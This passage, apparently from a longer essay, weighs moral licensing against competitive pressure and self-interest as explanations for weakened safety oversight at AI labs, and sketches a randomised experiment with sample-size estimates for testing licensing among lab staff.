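In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) distinguishes "ethics washing", which is deliberate image-making, from a process in which ethical oversight still exists but loses influence under competitive pressure. He compared public documents and reports about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and found common problems, including review teams with less authority, staff who found it harder to raise concerns with senior people, and pressure to release products quickly.

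Most of the companies Frimpong studied don't present safety as their reason for existing. If oversight weakened there too, licensing isn't needed to explain why it might weaken at Anthropic. However, Frimpong deliberately chose companies that faced intense competition. Without comparing them to companies that faced less, he can't show that competition caused the problems.

A more pessimistic theory combines sincerity with self-interest. On this view, most people at a lab mean well, and the company funds safety research and adopts careful policies as long as they require little sacrifice. When safety seriously conflicts with the company's power, the company chooses power, and people adjust their story about themselves until the decision seems responsible. Those who can't adjust leave or lose their jobs.

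This differs from licensing because the company makes the risky choice first, for other reasons, and its staff repair their self-image afterwards. In licensing, a favourable self-image comes first and makes the risky choice easier. An outsider who hears employees call a decision responsible can't tell which came first without a measure of how they saw themselves before the decision.

The theory could also become impossible to disprove, since a supporter can always say that a lab's sacrifice was small. One supporter avoided this by naming a possible exception in advance. He said he would think better of Anthropic if its clash with the Department of War ended the partnership and badly hurt the company, but Anthropic remained a frontier lab.

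Others think the theory underestimates how easily people can disagree with their employer. A researcher can stay at a lab, think some of its decisions are wrong and feel no need to justify them. Departures from OpenAI are also weaker evidence than they look, because people throughout the industry change jobs often.

Refusing outside scrutiny also has several possible explanations. The Bloomberg columnist in Mint wrote that Anthropic had recently refused to let a British AI security agency test its latest model. A company might do that because it trusts its own carefulness too much, because it wants to protect trade secrets, or because it has a launch date to meet.

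### A direct test

Psychologists have mostly studied licensing in students and online volunteers, and it's unclear whether anyone has measured it among AI developers. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), a preprint reviewing 130 studies, argues that engineers under competitive pressure concentrate on what they can measure, such as speed and benchmark rankings, and neglect less obvious harms to people. It relies partly on general theories of moral disengagement and limited attention, so it is weak evidence about frontier labs. But it suggests another way to distinguish the explanations. If deadlines cause the lapses, the lapses should cluster before launches, whether or not the company has recently done something admirable.

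An experiment could test licensing more directly. Researchers would recruit staff from several labs and ask each of them whether to release a fictional model now or wait a month while a rival prepared a similar product. The model's test results would be ambiguous, and one important evaluation would be unfinished.

Before deciding whether to release the model, a randomly chosen half of the participants would read and write about their own lab's safety record, and the other half about something neutral, such as the history of its offices. The first group should release the model more often than the second if licensing works as proposed, and less often if thinking about the record makes people want to live up to it.

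A good record is also evidence about the new model, because a company that tested its past models carefully may have tested this one carefully too. The researchers could control for this by giving all participants the same facts about the lab's record at the start and varying only whether they write about it before or after they decide. They should also choose examples that give no information about the fictional model, such as support for a safety law.

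Participants would then estimate the chance that the model causes serious harm. People relying on credentials should release it more often because they think it's safer, whereas people spending credits should do so despite considering it just as dangerous.

The same experiment could test some of the rival explanations. Another group could read that a competitor was only a week from launching, which would show how much competition matters, and a further group could read about a recent rise in their company's share price. Testing for selection would need a different method, such as surveying recruits before they start work and every year afterwards, and following up with those who leave.

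To study the effect of an audience, the researchers could tell half the participants in each group that colleagues would see their decision and what they had written about the lab. The others would answer anonymously.

Such a study would need roughly 700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, about the size Many Labs 3 found. Detecting an effect of 0.5, which is plausible only when others are watching, would take about 64 people in each group. Showing that licensing is stronger by 0.5 with an audience than without one would take about 500 people in total.

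Many participants would guess the study's purpose, since people at AI labs have read a lot about their own possible biases. The researchers could hide the reminder inside a longer survey about the company, but a fictional release would still put nobody's money or safety at risk. Labs could partly solve that problem by varying the order of documents in real, low-stakes reviews, so that some reviewers read about the company's record before judging a product and others afterwards. An outside body should run the study under an agreement that lets it publish any result, because a lab would have a reason to hide an embarrassing one.
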